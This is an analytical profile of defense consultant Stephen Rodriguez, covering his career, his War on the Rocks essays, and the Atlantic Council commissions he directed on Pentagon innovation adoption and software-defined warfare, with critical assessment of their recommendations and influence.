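# Stephen Rodriguez, defense innovation advisor at the Atlantic Council

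## From intelligence work to defense technology consulting, 2001 to 2020

Stephen Rodriguez is a consultant, investor and company board member who works to bring commercial technology into the US military. He founded the consulting firm One Defense and is a senior advisor at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, where he directed two commissions on how the US Department of Defense adopts new technology. He is also an operating partner at the venture capital firm DCVC and chairs a defense technology board at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, according to *Stephen Rodriguez*, a profile on The Org, an online directory of company staff.

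The Atlantic Council works on international affairs through reports, events and commentary. Its Forward Defense program, part of the Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security, covers military strategy, military technology and the defense industry. Going by the Atlantic Council's *Stephen Rodriguez* page, Rodriguez has directed commissions, published articles and spoken on panels as a senior advisor there, alongside his business career. In a December 2024 podcast, Building the Base's *Nadia Schadlow and Stephen Rodriguez*, he said that think tanks let an investor and entrepreneur keep "one foot in the water" of Washington policy.

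### How the Pentagon buys technology

Defense acquisition is how the Pentagon sets requirements for equipment and software, budgets and contracts for them, and tests and fields them. It is slow, and getting the money is often the slowest part. A military service that likes a product normally has to write a requirement for it and wait for a place in a budget that officials plan years ahead before it can sign a large contract. A product that gets its own continuing funding becomes a "program of record", which means fairly dependable sales. The biggest programs go to prime contractors, companies such as Lockheed Martin that hold the main contract for a weapon system and hire others to make parts of it. The defense industrial base consists of the primes and all the smaller firms that design, make and maintain what the military uses.

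A working prototype may never become a funded military program. People in the field call the gap between the two the "valley of death". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described a fairly mild case in *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025). Developers finished two prototypes of a small underwater drone for the Navy in 2019. One won a production contract in 2023, but the other still had none. A prime contractor can wait four years, but a start-up living on its investors' money often can't. A big technology company has little reason to wait because, as Rodriguez and Zega pointed out in *Five New Rules for Defense Innovation* (2015), it can sell a commercial product at lower risk and a higher margin.

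The commercial market is also far larger. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, argued in *Linking National Security and Innovation* that commercial returns far exceed those from defense. The Pentagon is also difficult to supply. GAO mentions slow awards and cost accounting systems that only the government requires. Rodriguez and Zega also cited audits and claims on a company's intellectual property, and quoted former deputy defense secretary John Hamre's estimate that regulation adds 30 percent to the cost of a typical program.

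Rodriguez recalled on Building the Base that when he tried to interest venture capitalists in defense in 2014 and 2015, several well-known firms told him they would never invest in it. They feared regulation, shocks outside their control and bad headlines. He admitted that his efforts were self-interested.

By then the Pentagon had also begun to worry about this gap. In late 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced what became the Third Offset Strategy. An "offset" is a technological lead that makes up for some advantage of the enemy's. *Innovation Tradecraft*, an article in the Army journal Parameters, explains that the first two offsets answered a specific problem, the larger size of Soviet forces, while the third was an attempt to reinvent the process of innovation. RAND's *Advice for Defense Innovators* (2015) describes the aim as focusing technology development so that US forces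 could operate in harder combat environments. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, wanted to combine advanced technology with new ways of fighting, according to Grundman Advisory's *The New Game Of Innovation In A&D* (2015). In April 2015 Hagel's successor, Ash Carter, opened an office in Mountain View, California, to deal with technology companies directly. The office, then called the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), is now the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU).

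### From Booz Allen to One Defense

Rodriguez began his career in 2001, shortly before the September 11 attacks. On the podcast he said it began "in the intelligence community". New America, a think tank where he was later a senior fellow, says he started at Booz Allen Hamilton, a private company that does a great deal of work for the government, and lists the intelligence agencies among those he supported there. The accounts are compatible, but the podcast alone could suggest that he was a government employee, while New America describes him as a contractor.

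Rodriguez's work at Booz Allen included designing wargames, exercises in which players act out a conflict so that planners can see how it might go. He specialized in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. New America describes him as "the lead architect" of the wargames Thor's Hammer, Schriever II and III, and Cyber Storm, but a nearly identical profile at The Org has "a lead architect". The second description is safer because these were large exercises with many designers, and people often supply such profiles themselves.

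Rodriguez's biographies agree that he worked in Colombia, Armenia, Azerbaijan and Afghanistan, but differ slightly on what he did there. The Atlantic Council says he has been in and out of government and describes his work in those countries as "operational service". An older biography, the May 2014 *Stephen Rodriguez* page from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, lists the four countries under 13 years of "strategic planning, intelligence analysis and business development", so some of that time may have been commercial. Neither biography gives dates or agencies for this work.

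Rodriguez earned a business degree at Texas A&M University and a master's at Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service, where he wrote a thesis on conflict resolution in the Caucasus. According to New America, the thesis led to an invitation in late 2006 to join the transition team of Robert Gates, the incoming defense secretary. Rodriguez himself has said that he worked for Gates when Gates replaced Donald Rumsfeld.

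Rodriguez said on the podcast that a former manager from the intelligence world recruited him to a venture-backed technology company, which he did not name. He "ended up running" it and exited in 2010. The company was very probably Sentia Group, a venture-backed artificial intelligence firm where New America lists him as a vice president between Booz Allen and his next employer. It is the only venture-backed company in that stretch of his biography, and its business suited someone with a background in game theory. Sentia's chief operating officer co-wrote *Senturion* (Abdollahian, Baranick and colleagues, 2006), a National Defense University paper on a computer model for predicting political events. The rank doesn't match, since no biography gives Rodriguez the title of chief executive, although a vice president can end up running a small company. His exit may have been a sale of the company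 or only of his own stake.

After Sentia he was chief marketing officer of NCL Holdings, which New America calls an international defense corporation. By May 2014 he was a principal at Scout Ventures, a fund for early-stage companies, and had started Coldon Strategic Advisors, an import and export business. At the same time or later, he was a venture partner at Abundance Partners and SineWave Ventures, a role that typically involves helping a fund find and advise companies without being a full partner. War on the Rocks' *Stephen Rodriguez* page, however, calls him a partner at SineWave. He also worked on the defense policy teams of the Mitt Romney and Jeb Bush presidential campaigns, according to Eventible's *Stephen Rodriguez*, a conference speaker listing.

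The founding date of One Defense is uncertain. The Org and me.sh's *Stephen Rodriguez*, an automatically compiled profile, both give 2011, but the 2014 biography mentions Coldon and not One Defense. In a November 2015 article, Rodriguez and a co-author used "One Defense" as the name of an approach they thought the Pentagon should adopt. The article's author note listed him at Abundance Partners. The Pentagon named the firm as a partner in a new program in October 2016, and Rodriguez was signing articles as its founder in 2017. He may have consulted on his own from 2011 and named the business later, but the evidence from the time favors a start around 2016.

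Its description has changed too. New America describes it as a network of technology companies, venture firms and research universities, while the Atlantic Council describes it as a consulting firm that uses machine learning to find products. The work is much the same in both descriptions. It finds commercial hardware or software that the military could use and helps bring it into service. Neither description includes a client, a fee or an explanation of how the machine learning works, so it's hard to judge how much of the search relies on software and how much on Rodriguez's contacts.

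Rodriguez also held several part-time posts while consulting. By mid-2017 he was a visiting professor at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, and a fellow at New America. His Atlantic Council role began in 2018, if me.sh is right, and the council was calling him a senior advisor by February 2020.

### The National Security Innovation Network

Rodriguez's largest claim about these years, made on Building the Base, is that he "had the chance to stand up" what is now the National Security Innovation Network (NSIN), a Pentagon organization. He called it "one of my babies" and said the people behind the Third Offset Strategy had needed help from anyone with experience in both policy and technology.

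NSIN was originally called MD5. The Department of Defense's *MD5* announcement of October 2016 describes a partnership between the Pentagon, New York University and other research universities, which opened with a three-day contest in Brooklyn to build disaster-relief technology. MD5 offered entrepreneurs training, contacts, and access to military laboratories and inventions, but did not buy shares in start-ups. The announcement names Adam Jay Harrison as director and lists One Defense, General Electric and Columbia University among the partners, but does not mention Rodriguez.

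*What is Military District 5* (Aughenbaugh and Harrison, 2017), an interview with Harrison about the idea's origin, does not mention it either. Harrison traced the idea to a summer study that New York University sponsored in 2015 and to a change in his own thinking. After years of looking for technology the military could use, he had decided that the shortage was of people who could match technology to military problems.

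Rodriguez appears to have been close to this work. In March 2015, before the program existed, he and Harrison wrote a War on the Rocks article on acquisition reform with three other people. By May 2017 he was a visiting research fellow at the National Defense University, at Fort McNair in Washington, where MD5 was based. It is therefore quite believable that he helped. But the official accounts describe Harrison as being in charge and list Rodriguez's firm among the partners. If "stand up" means that he founded the organization, Rodriguez himself is the only source for that claim.

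NSIN grew into a modest program, with offices in 11 regional technology centers by 2021. That spring NSIN (2021) put 66 entrepreneurs into 22 teams for four months to find out whether inventions from military laboratories could sell. Its funding reached $77 million in fiscal year 2023. DIU took it over from mid-2023, with the stated aim of reducing duplication, and the old NSIN website now sends visitors to DIU's. HigherGov's *National Security Innovation Network*, a page of federal budget data, shows $21.2 million for 2024, $1.6 million for 2025 and a request for $21.2 million for 2026. Despite the drop, some of the work may have continued under other budget lines, since DIU's total funding, NSIN included, rose by 431 percent in fiscal 2024. In January 2026, DIU itself got a new director, Owen West, and a new status within the department, according to its *Defense Innovation Unit Announces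 New Director, Designation as Defense Field Activity* (2026).

### The essays of 2015 to 2020

Most of Rodriguez's early writing appeared in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about military affairs. Its readers include many of the officials a defense consultant would want to reach. According to New America, Rodriguez serves on the magazine's board.

Rodriguez's two main articles of 2015 respond to the Pentagon's efforts to attract Silicon Valley companies, with less enthusiasm than one might expect from a venture investor. In "Five New Rules", Rodriguez and Sam Zega, then a strategy director at the aerospace company Airbus Group, accepted that the military needed unfamiliar suppliers but thought it was neglecting the ones it already had. They argued that no start-up would build a B-2 bomber, but one might well supply technology for it while an established contractor dealt with the bureaucracy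 and carried part of the risk. They conceded that such partnerships would not make acquisition cheaper or faster.

They also wanted the Pentagon to be a better customer, with fewer regulations, quicker contracts, more tolerance of early failure, and an investment plan it would stick to. As an example, they cited the Army scout helicopter, on which industry and the Army had spent about seven years and hundreds of millions of dollars in the third attempt in a row to produce nothing. They argued that a company that has been through that will sensibly spend its cash on buying back its own shares.

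Two months later Rodriguez and Gregg Sypeck, a strategy consultant, criticized DIUx in *One Defense*, published in War on the Rocks. The new office was supposed to improve communication with technology companies, but they argued that outsiders stayed away mainly because selling to the Pentagon wasn't worth the time and money, and that a friendlier office in California would not change the margins, the rules or the distrust. They proposed bringing the military, established contractors and newcomers into one system, and making more use of "other transaction" agreements, which are contracts exempt from most federal procurement regulations.

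The Pentagon later moved toward the article's last recommendation. In May 2016 Carter relaunched DIUx, and the office built its new contracting process on other transaction agreements. GAO counted 450 prototype awards through fiscal 2023, of which 62 had led to production. Nothing indicates that the article influenced this, and many others were recommending the same thing. The results also partly support the article's pessimism, since DIU aimed to make awards within 60 to 90 days and 85 percent took longer than 90.

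The second half of the article is closer to a prospectus. It promises results "when executed by a seasoned team with access to a diverse network", and one of its authors soon ran a firm of the same name that offered a version of the service. This doesn't make the diagnosis wrong, but it means Rodriguez was both describing a problem and selling help with it from the start.

In *Good to Great* (2017), Rodriguez wanted the Pentagon to copy NASA, whose program for commercial flights to orbit had helped turn SpaceX into a reliable supplier. He also wanted the Pentagon to put more venture capitalists on its advisory boards and send entrepreneurs through organizations such as MD5. The article leaves out that One Defense had been an MD5 partner.

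In 2017, Rodriguez wrote *America Needs a New 'Dreadnought Strategy'* for Foreign Policy with Leo Blanken of the Naval Postgraduate School and the economist Jason Lepore. It argues that a country with a technological lead should sometimes hold new technology back, because rivals copy whatever it fields and save themselves the cost of the research. Nearly everything else Rodriguez has published is about getting technology into use sooner. The article's main example is the British navy before the First World War. Submarines threatened Britain's surface fleet more than they helped it, so for decades the navy examined each promising design and quietly dropped it. In a 1901 memorandum, the navy's controller, Arthur Wilson, credited this policy with delaying the submarine by about 20 years. Britain reversed the policy when Germany began a serious naval buildup, and by 1914 it had the larger submarine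 fleet. The article contrasts this with the F-22 and F-35 fighters, which the United States developed when it had no rival in the air, and from which China probably stole technology for its J-31.

On this view the valley of death can be useful, because a government that chose carefully what to develop and when to reveal it would want to hold back some finished research. But the British navy could largely control what the royal shipyards produced, while the paper acknowledged that artificial intelligence and biotechnology were advancing in private companies outside the state's control. The strategy therefore loses most of its use in the fields the paper treated as most worrying. It works better for something like a stealth fighter, where the government is the only domestic buyer. Rodriguez's later commission work firmly favored speed instead.

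A few days later, in *Eisenhower Meets Trump*, Rodriguez (2017) defended President Trump's executive order for a review of the defense industrial base. Rodriguez wrote that the industry had been shrinking for decades and was not the all-powerful force many people imagined. At a 1993 dinner that became known as the "last supper", the Pentagon's leaders had told their main suppliers that about half of them would have to merge or go under. More than $55 billion of mergers followed in five years. By 2017 only one company could repair the military's submarine propellers. Rodriguez's complaint about the order was that the review's findings were due in April 2018, too late for that year's five-year budget plan.

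The article's history is stronger than its reading of Eisenhower. Rodriguez concluded that Eisenhower used his 1961 farewell address to warn against losing the commercial manufacturing behind American power. But in the passage Rodriguez quotes, Eisenhower explained that the country could no longer count on civilian manufacturers to switch to weapons in an emergency, and so had been forced to create a permanent arms industry. That is an argument for keeping such an industry, which fits Rodriguez's position, but it has little to do with protecting commercial factories.

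China had figured in the "Dreadnought" and "Eisenhower" articles, and in February 2020 it became Rodriguez's main subject. On February 18 the Atlantic Council noted that the Wall Street Journal had quoted Rodriguez as saying that China lagged in business adoption of AI. That judgment predates ChatGPT by almost three years and is not evidence of where Chinese companies stand now.

Six days later he published *The U.S. Military's Investment Ecosystem is Missing in Action* (2020). According to the Atlantic Council's summary, *Rodriguez writes War on the Rocks article on US military investment ecosystem* (2020), he argued that Chinese investment in American technology firms was opening a way into critical US systems, and that Washington had done little to counter it or to encourage innovation at home. Rodriguez saw this as a deliberate effort by the Chinese Communist Party. Joking sourly about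 the Third Offset Strategy, he said that after years of warnings the country had offset only its own ability to respond. He wanted the government to support innovation and critical manufacturing, and to stop pushing companies to move abroad, sell themselves to foreign competitors or leave the defense business.

War on the Rocks asked him in February 2024 whether the argument had held up. The magazine's introduction to Rodriguez (2024), in *Rewind and Reconnoiter*, dates the original article to 2022, but its own list of his articles and the Naval Postgraduate School's library record date it to 2020. The error makes the changes he described look faster than they were. Rodriguez thought the defensive half of the problem had gone fairly well. Reform and stricter enforcement at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security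 risks, had "dramatically curtailed adversarial capital", and universities and defense laboratories had tightened access to their research. As he put it, the country had plugged the holes in the ship but was still struggling to sail in the right direction at speed.

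## The Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption, 2022 to 2024

By the time of that interview, Rodriguez had spent about 18 months on the problem of how slowly the Pentagon adopts new technology. In the summer of 2022, the Atlantic Council set up a commission to help speed up adoption, according to its *Introducing the Commission on Defense Innovation* (2024). A think tank's commission has no legal power. It gets well-known people to back a set of proposals, then tries to persuade officials to carry them out.

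Mark Esper, a former defense secretary, and Deborah Lee James, a former Air Force secretary, co-chaired the commission. The other members included Ellen Lord, who had run weapons buying for the whole Pentagon; Robert Work, who had promoted the Third Offset Strategy; and the venture capitalist Josh Wolfe. A separate group of "industry commissioners" came from companies such as Palantir and Booz Allen, which had an interest in what the commission recommended.

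Rodriguez ran the project but was neither a commissioner nor an author. The *Atlantic Council Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption interim report* (Lofgren, McNamara and Modigliani, April 12, 2023) and the final report, *Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption* (McNamara, Modigliani and colleagues, January 2024), both credit him as "commission director" and Clementine Starling, who ran the Forward Defense program, as program director. The recommendations belong to the commissioners, who backed the interim report unanimously, as Esper and James wrote in Defense One's *Want More Pentagon Innovation?* (2023). It is hard to tell how much of the content came from Rodriguez, but one proposal, a working group on getting prime contractors to use more start-up technology, is close to what he and Zega had argued in 2015.

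### The adoption problem

Five days after the interim report came out, Starling and Rodriguez (2023) argued in a Defense News article, *How to accelerate innovation adoption at the Pentagon*, that the United States has plenty of innovation but the Pentagon has trouble adopting it. Adoption means finding existing technology, buying it, fitting it into military equipment and getting it to the troops. Esper and James had made the argument in nearly the same words in the interim report's foreword. Work, Brown and Lord (2024), in *Innovation Adoption for All*, credit the line to Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, in 2018.

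The article blamed long budget cycles, bureaucratic hurdles and inconsistent requirements that crush start-ups, according to a summary on The Runway, an Australian air force website. The commission reported that the federal government's share of national research and development had fallen below 20 percent by 2020, while the Pentagon's buying process still assumed that the government was the main funder. It also reported that the defense industrial base had shrunk by 40 percent in a decade, that the military often received equipment built to requirements more than ten years old, and that only "a small percentage" of its prototypes went into production.

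The figures show fairly well that much of the useful technology now comes from outside the government. They are weaker evidence that adoption is the problem, because some prototypes ought to fail, and the commission didn't estimate how many good ones the Pentagon had lost. A 2025 article in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, calls much start-up innovation "fool's gold" that never gets past an initial concept. It also blames the procurement bureaucracy, but if it is right about the products, faster buying would also mean buying more that don't work.

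Starling and Rodriguez went further than the commission once, when they wrote that American troops increasingly go to war with less advanced technology than Russia, China or civilians have. The final report contains no comparison of equipment that would support this.

### The ten recommendations

The interim report made ten recommendations. The final report kept them and added eight case studies.

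1. *Introduce a new capability portfolio model.* Five senior officials would each manage a group of related programs as a whole.
2. *Consolidate program elements.* The Pentagon and Congress would eliminate at least 200 budget lines a year for three years by merging small ones.
3. *Reset reprogramming authorities.* Officials could move more money between budget lines without asking Congress first.
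4. *Modernize the DoD to align with the twenty-first century industrial base.* DIU would report to the deputy defense secretary and get more staff and money.
5. *Strengthen alignment of capital markets to defense outcomes.* Companies mostly owned by venture capital firms could compete for small-business research grants.
6. *Incentivize tech companies to do business with the DoD.* Over $20 billion would shift from research to procurement, and fewer contracts would fall under the government's special accounting rules.
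7. *Modernize budget documents.* Six-page program overviews with links to supporting details, backed by a searchable database, would replace documents that run to tens of thousands of pages.
8. *Establish bridge fund for successfully demonstrated technologies.* A $250 million pilot would pay for products that did well in military exercises.
9. *Scale the Space Development Agency model.* Other parts of the military would copy a Space Force agency that fields existing technology quickly.
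10. *Modernize the DoD's requirements system.* Approval would take months, with a separate quick route for commercial products.

The portfolio model is the most ambitious proposal. The Pentagon buys equipment through more than 1,000 programs, each with its own requirements, budget and contracts. A program executive officer, who oversees a portfolio of them, may find a better product midyear but have no program it fits. The Army, Navy, Air Force, Special Operations Command and one defense agency would each choose an executive officer to test the new model. The officer would work from one short statement of what the whole portfolio needs, which the Joint Staff would have 30 days to approve, and could then shift effort among competing products. Each portfolio would get at least $20 million a year for three years to set this up.

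That freedom is of little use if officials can't move money between budget lines. Congress funds the Pentagon through these lines, each with a stated purpose, and officials draw them up two to three years ahead. The 2023 request had about 1,800 lines for research and procurement, almost 700 of them under $20 million. Moving money between lines is called reprogramming, and it needs advance approval from four congressional committees if the amount exceeds $10 million or 20 percent of the line, whichever is less. The commission wanted fewer, larger lines. Special Operations Command had already cut its research lines from 29 in 2012 to 13 in 2023 by merging them. The commission also wanted to let officials notify Congress instead of seeking advance approval, and move the money unless Congress objected within 30 days.

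Officials can begin a small "new start", a project that Congress has not yet funded, by sending Congress a letter. The $20 million limit on these projects applies to the cost of the entire project. In a related change, the commission wanted the limit to apply to the cost in one fiscal year instead.

Setting requirements causes a separate delay. In 2023 a major purchase normally went through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), in which the services and the Joint Staff agreed on what a system must do before anyone bought it. This makes some sense for a submarine, but the specification for software that a company already sells can be out of date before it is approved. The commission proposed that officials outside JCIDS would only have to confirm that a commercial product meets a military need. For everything else, senior leaders would step in if approval took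 more than six months for software or twelve for hardware.

### A drone company under both sets of rules

In one of the commission's hypothetical examples, a company demonstrates a swarm of small underwater surveillance drones at a naval exercise in summer 2024. Production would cost $15 million in the first year and $45 million over three years.

Under the old rules, the Navy likes the drones and starts writing a requirement, but it also needs a budget line. The 2025 budget request has already gone to Congress and the Navy has mostly settled its plans for 2026, so the first realistic chance is fiscal 2027, which begins in October 2026. The commission put the usual wait after a successful demonstration at two to four years, and the company may run out of money during that time. The Navy could try to move money sooner, but $15 million is over the reprogramming limit and $45 million is over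 the limit for starting a project by letter, so it would need the committees' approval.

Under the proposed rules, the portfolio already has an approved need for underwater surveillance. The executive officer finds $15 million in a delayed program and notifies Congress. The first-year cost is below $20 million, so a letter is enough to start the project. If nobody objects within 30 days, the Navy can sign the contract. The bridge fund could also pay. The commission imagined a contract within 60 days and drones in service in 2025.

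That could save two years or more, but it covers only the first $15 million. The Navy still has to fit the other $30 million into its regular budget. If it doesn't, the company still reaches the valley of death, but a year later and with a bigger payroll.

The final report's case studies also complicate the argument, because their successes happened under the old rules. The Army began looking for a small reconnaissance drone in late 2019, used DIU to attract more than 30 unfamiliar suppliers, and got over 1,000 systems in less than three years. A Navy technology office replaced a 500-page requirements document with a ten-page one. A determined office could evidently do a good deal without new laws. The commission answered that it wanted to make such cases normal, which is reasonable but leaves open whether the rules or the people matter more.

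### Flexible money and congressional control

The most serious objection to the budget proposals is that they weaken Congress's control over spending. Elected members use budget lines to decide what the military may buy, and their decision has less force if officials can move the money afterwards. Senate appropriators acted on roughly this concern. They supported the intent of merging budget lines but required the Pentagon to coordinate with them before merging any in the 2025 request, according to the commission's slide deck, *Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption* (Atlantic Council, 2024).

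The commission had tried to meet the objection in advance. Under its proposal, Congress would keep a veto for 30 days, and advance approval would still be required for larger new starts and for anything Congress had cut or refused to fund. Merged budget lines would still have to show their major contents, and the five portfolios would report every year. The commission also argued that the existing detail doesn't give Congress much control. In the 2023 budget, the F-35 fighter alone was spread over 16 lines, and a member who wanted to know its cost had to piece together the total.

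This is a good answer on reprogramming, although the 30-day limit favors the Pentagon, since a committee too busy to respond is treated as having consented. It works less well for merging budget lines, because moving money within a single large line isn't reprogramming and so wouldn't be subject to the veto. Congress would depend on the better budget documents proposed in the seventh recommendation, and would be wise to ask for those first. The final report acknowledged that Congress did not trust the Pentagon to turn delegated decisions into faster adoption.

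### What the government adopted

In February 2024 Rodriguez said that the commission had led Congress and the Pentagon to enact several of its recommendations, according to the Atlantic Council's *Rodriguez in War on the Rocks on Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption* (2024). The final report had counted six of the ten recommendations as implemented "fully or in part" by November 2023, and Breaking Defense's *While DoD progresses on innovative tech, more work left to be done* reported progress on all ten. Both counts are generous, because Congress had not yet agreed on the year's defense bills in November and many of the actions on the commission's list were passages in House or Senate drafts.

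Some of those passages became law. Section 811 of the defense authorization act of December 22, 2023 ordered the Pentagon to streamline its requirements process by 2025 and make the fullest use of commercial products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA* (2024). It also calls for faster and more iterative requirements for software and AI, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 811 ("Modernizing the Department of Defense requirements process")* (2023). The section is close to the commission's tenth recommendation, and the Senate's version came after the interim report, so the commission plausibly had some influence. But Congress dropped a House pilot program for buying expendable systems to meet urgent needs, which the commission had counted as progress on its bridge fund. The October 2024 slides mark two more items as "Not in final bill".

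The clearest case of the commission's influence is in the Navy. In September 2023, the Navy's acquisition chief cited the commission when choosing the integrated warfare systems office to try out portfolio management. The commission had asked for five such portfolios by the end of that year, and this was the only formal pilot its final report named. The Pentagon already had a directive on capability portfolios, which it updated in 2023, so the general idea was not new.

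DIU is a weaker case of the commission's influence. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin made it report directly to him in April 2023, the month of the interim report, which is too soon for the published report to have had much influence. The commission's earlier interviews with more than 70 officials and others may have helped. When technology companies and investors endorsed the recommendations on June 23 in the *Defense Acquisition Reform Letter* (2023), they treated DIU's promotion as done and asked for staff and money. DIU's funding increased greatly in fiscal 2024, but the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, still wanted a bigger budget for it in January 2025, as Albon (2025) reported in *Trump's Pentagon should expand innovation hub, tech panel says*.

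The commission's budget proposals made the least progress. The only development on reprogramming listed in the slides by October 2024 was that another commission had also recommended changes. Congress had created that commission to study Pentagon budgeting in the authorization act for fiscal 2022, before the Atlantic Council's commission existed. Its proposals overlapped heavily with the Atlantic Council's and included merging the categories that divide up research money, as Herman described for the Hudson Institute. Any later budget reform therefore has at least two possible sources, and the commission Congress created has the stronger claim to credit.

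Rodriguez was right that the government had adopted several of the ideas, at least in part, but his claim that the recommendations "led to" the government's actions is mostly unproven. The Atlantic Council's *Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption tracker* (2024) more carefully describes many of those actions as "consistent with" the recommendations.

The largest changes came under the next administration. In August 2025 the Pentagon ordered an end to JCIDS, which the commission had only wanted to modernize. That November Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a "Warfighting Acquisition System" in which portfolio acquisition executives replace program executive officers. The commission, like many others, had argued for this direction, but the change goes well beyond the five trial portfolios it had proposed.

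In late 2026, people were still debating how to make the reforms work. AEI's *Durable Defense* (2026) warned that the Pentagon's bureaucracy has a history of outlasting reformers. In *Why the last tactical mile is crucial to acquisition reform*, McGrady (2026) argued that the changes still had to reach the troops who use the equipment.

There is also some evidence that speed carries risks. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the GAO found staff cuts had allowed weapons to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls in effectiveness and survivability. The commission had not asked for those cuts, but its ten recommendations mention testing only in passing, mostly as another process to improve or speed up.

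## Software-defined warfare and the case for faster military AI, 2023 to 2025

The Atlantic Council was setting up another commission, the Commission on Software-Defined Warfare, before the first had published its final report, again with Rodriguez as director. Edwards (2025), in *Atlantic Council Calls for DOD to Advance Software-Defined Warfare*, dates the new commission to December 2023, but the work may have begun a little earlier. At a press briefing on March 26, 2025, the day before the new commission released its report, a Forward Defense official said the program had hosted the commission for 18 months (Defense Writers Group, *The Commission on Software-Defined Warfare*, 2025).

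Mark Esper co-chaired again, this time with Christine Fox, a former acting deputy defense secretary, and Mung Chiang, an engineer and the president of Purdue University. McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin (2025) drew on more than seventy interviews and consultations for *Commission on Software-Defined Warfare* and took sole responsibility for its analysis and proposals. The commissioners, who included executives of companies that sell software to the military, no longer had to agree with the text, although the three co-chairs endorsed it in a foreword.

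### What software-defined warfare means

A device is "software-defined" when its functions depend mostly on code, so an update can change what it does without new hardware. Rodriguez said in a Building the Base episode recorded at the Reagan National Defense Forum in December 2024 that the commission's name was a play on such terms. Software-defined warfare extends the idea to the whole military. It means improving existing weapons through frequent updates and designing new ones around their software.

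The idea was several years old by then. In *Friction, Fog, and Failure in a Software-Defined Force*, Quitugua (2025) traces it from Project Maven, which brought machine learning into military targeting in 2017, to the Pentagon's software strategy of 2022. That year Jack Shanahan, a retired general who later joined the commission, argued that American military dominance would depend on rebuilding weapon systems around software.

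Rodriguez divided the commission's work into three "lines of effort". The first was new software for equipment the military already owns. He compared this to an iPhone or a Tesla, which can gain battery life from a software update alone. The second was new systems designed around software from the start, such as Titan, a ground station for targeting data that Palantir builds for the Army. The third was better office systems, and his example was the Pentagon's travel software. He joked that people who spent less time on it would have more time to be "lethal", a favorite word of Pete Hegseth, then in line to become defense secretary.

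He was most interested in what the Pentagon could do within a year or two. He argued that American strategy calls for defending Taiwan, deterring Russia and countering Iran with forces that can't do all of it. He said that the United States had used up ten years of stockpiles in a month or two in Ukraine, and had run out of Tomahawk missiles after a week of bombing the Houthis in Yemen. Those figures are loose conference remarks, but the concern is common. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also lists shallow munitions stocks among the military's weaknesses. Rodriguez admitted that his focus on the near term was also political, because officials with short horizons would have ignored a study of the military in 2032.

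This is a good argument for updating a radar that can't recognize a new kind of drone. It applies much less to the missile shortage he started from, because a software update can't supply more missiles. Gray and Rodriguez (2025) later conceded in *Titans, Trailblazers, and Translators* that software can't substitute for building ships and producing ammunition.

### The nine recommendations

On the podcast, Rodriguez promised ten recommendations. The published report has nine, although the web version by McNamara and colleagues still introduces them as "ten high-priority actions". The commission probably dropped one or merged two late in the process.

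1. *Mandate enterprise data and invest in AI enablers.* The whole Pentagon would share data and the tools for building AI.
2. *Ensure software interoperability and integration.* Systems from different companies would use open designs and common interfaces, and one office in each service would check that they work together.
3. *Modernize test and evaluation infrastructure.* The Pentagon would test more in simulation and let some companies certify their own products.
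4. *Enforce commercial as the default approach for software.* Officials would have to justify building custom software.
5. *Transform DoD software requirements.* Software for all but the largest programs would skip the JCIDS approval process, and developers would work from a list of needs that changes as users respond.
6. *Remove all restrictions on software funding.* Officials could pay for any kind of software work from research, procurement or operations money.
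7. *Measure what matters for DoD software.* Programs would report on their speed and quality, with goals such as more than one update a week and repairs to critical faults within a day.
8. *Enable software talent across the enterprise.* Senior leaders would take a course of about a week, and some staff would spend several months inside software companies.
9. *Fully establish a DoD software cadre.* The Pentagon would recruit 50 to 100 experienced engineers to advise programs and commands.

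The funding proposal concerns the separate money Congress gives the Pentagon for research, procurement, and operations and maintenance. The rules are meant for products that pass through those stages in order, which software does not. A substantial new feature may count as research, a complete system costing $250,000 or more as procurement, and a small fix as maintenance. McNamara and colleagues wrote that programs can spend months or years arguing about which category applies, while a command that has only maintenance money struggles to pay for an upgrade. They wanted officials to be able to use whichever kind of money they had, provided Congress had approved it for that system. The budget commission that Congress created had recommended the same change.

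### Shared data and AI tools

The authors complained that the Pentagon wasn't following its existing data strategy. They estimated that the military would generate about 352 terabytes of data a day in 2025 by assuming that a 2017 figure of 22 terabytes a day would double every two years.

Their description of what happens to AI projects is more useful. A team with a good idea often can't get the data, the computing tools or the work of earlier teams. It builds a prototype from scratch, with code nobody else can reuse. The prototype rarely leads to much, and when leadership changes, the next leader often starts again.

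The proposed remedy was to give the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI, the money to buy shared platforms. These would hold prepared data sets, trained models, and tools for deploying and governing them. Each service would appoint someone to find out what was available and what was missing. The Pentagon would also keep classified and unclassified data sets on which companies could demonstrate their products.

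In the authors' hypothetical example, the Army's 101st Airborne Division wants to automate part of its command and control and to get software for automatic target recognition, which picks out likely targets in sensor data. Its leaders first ask the AI office and the Army's chief information officer what already exists. They find prepared infrared sensor data, as well as language models trained to suggest courses of action, and build on both. In the web version, the division's experts then experiment with fitting the tool into their own decision-making. Once they have a basic working version, senior leaders plan to add it to the Army's next command system.

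This would save time and money. But the example, which goes from a basic working version to a plan for wider use, leaves out how often the software mistakes a truck for a tank, who checks, and who decides to fire. The authors did want "governed" AI tools, and the shared platforms would make checking easier, but the omission is still odd for target recognition, where a mistake can kill people.

### Commercial software by default

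Federal law already told the Pentagon to prefer commercial products, but the authors found that it kept writing its own software when clear alternatives were for sale. They also found that some of its "software factories", the military's in-house development teams, had grown to hundreds of people producing outdated work. They gave no cost figures.

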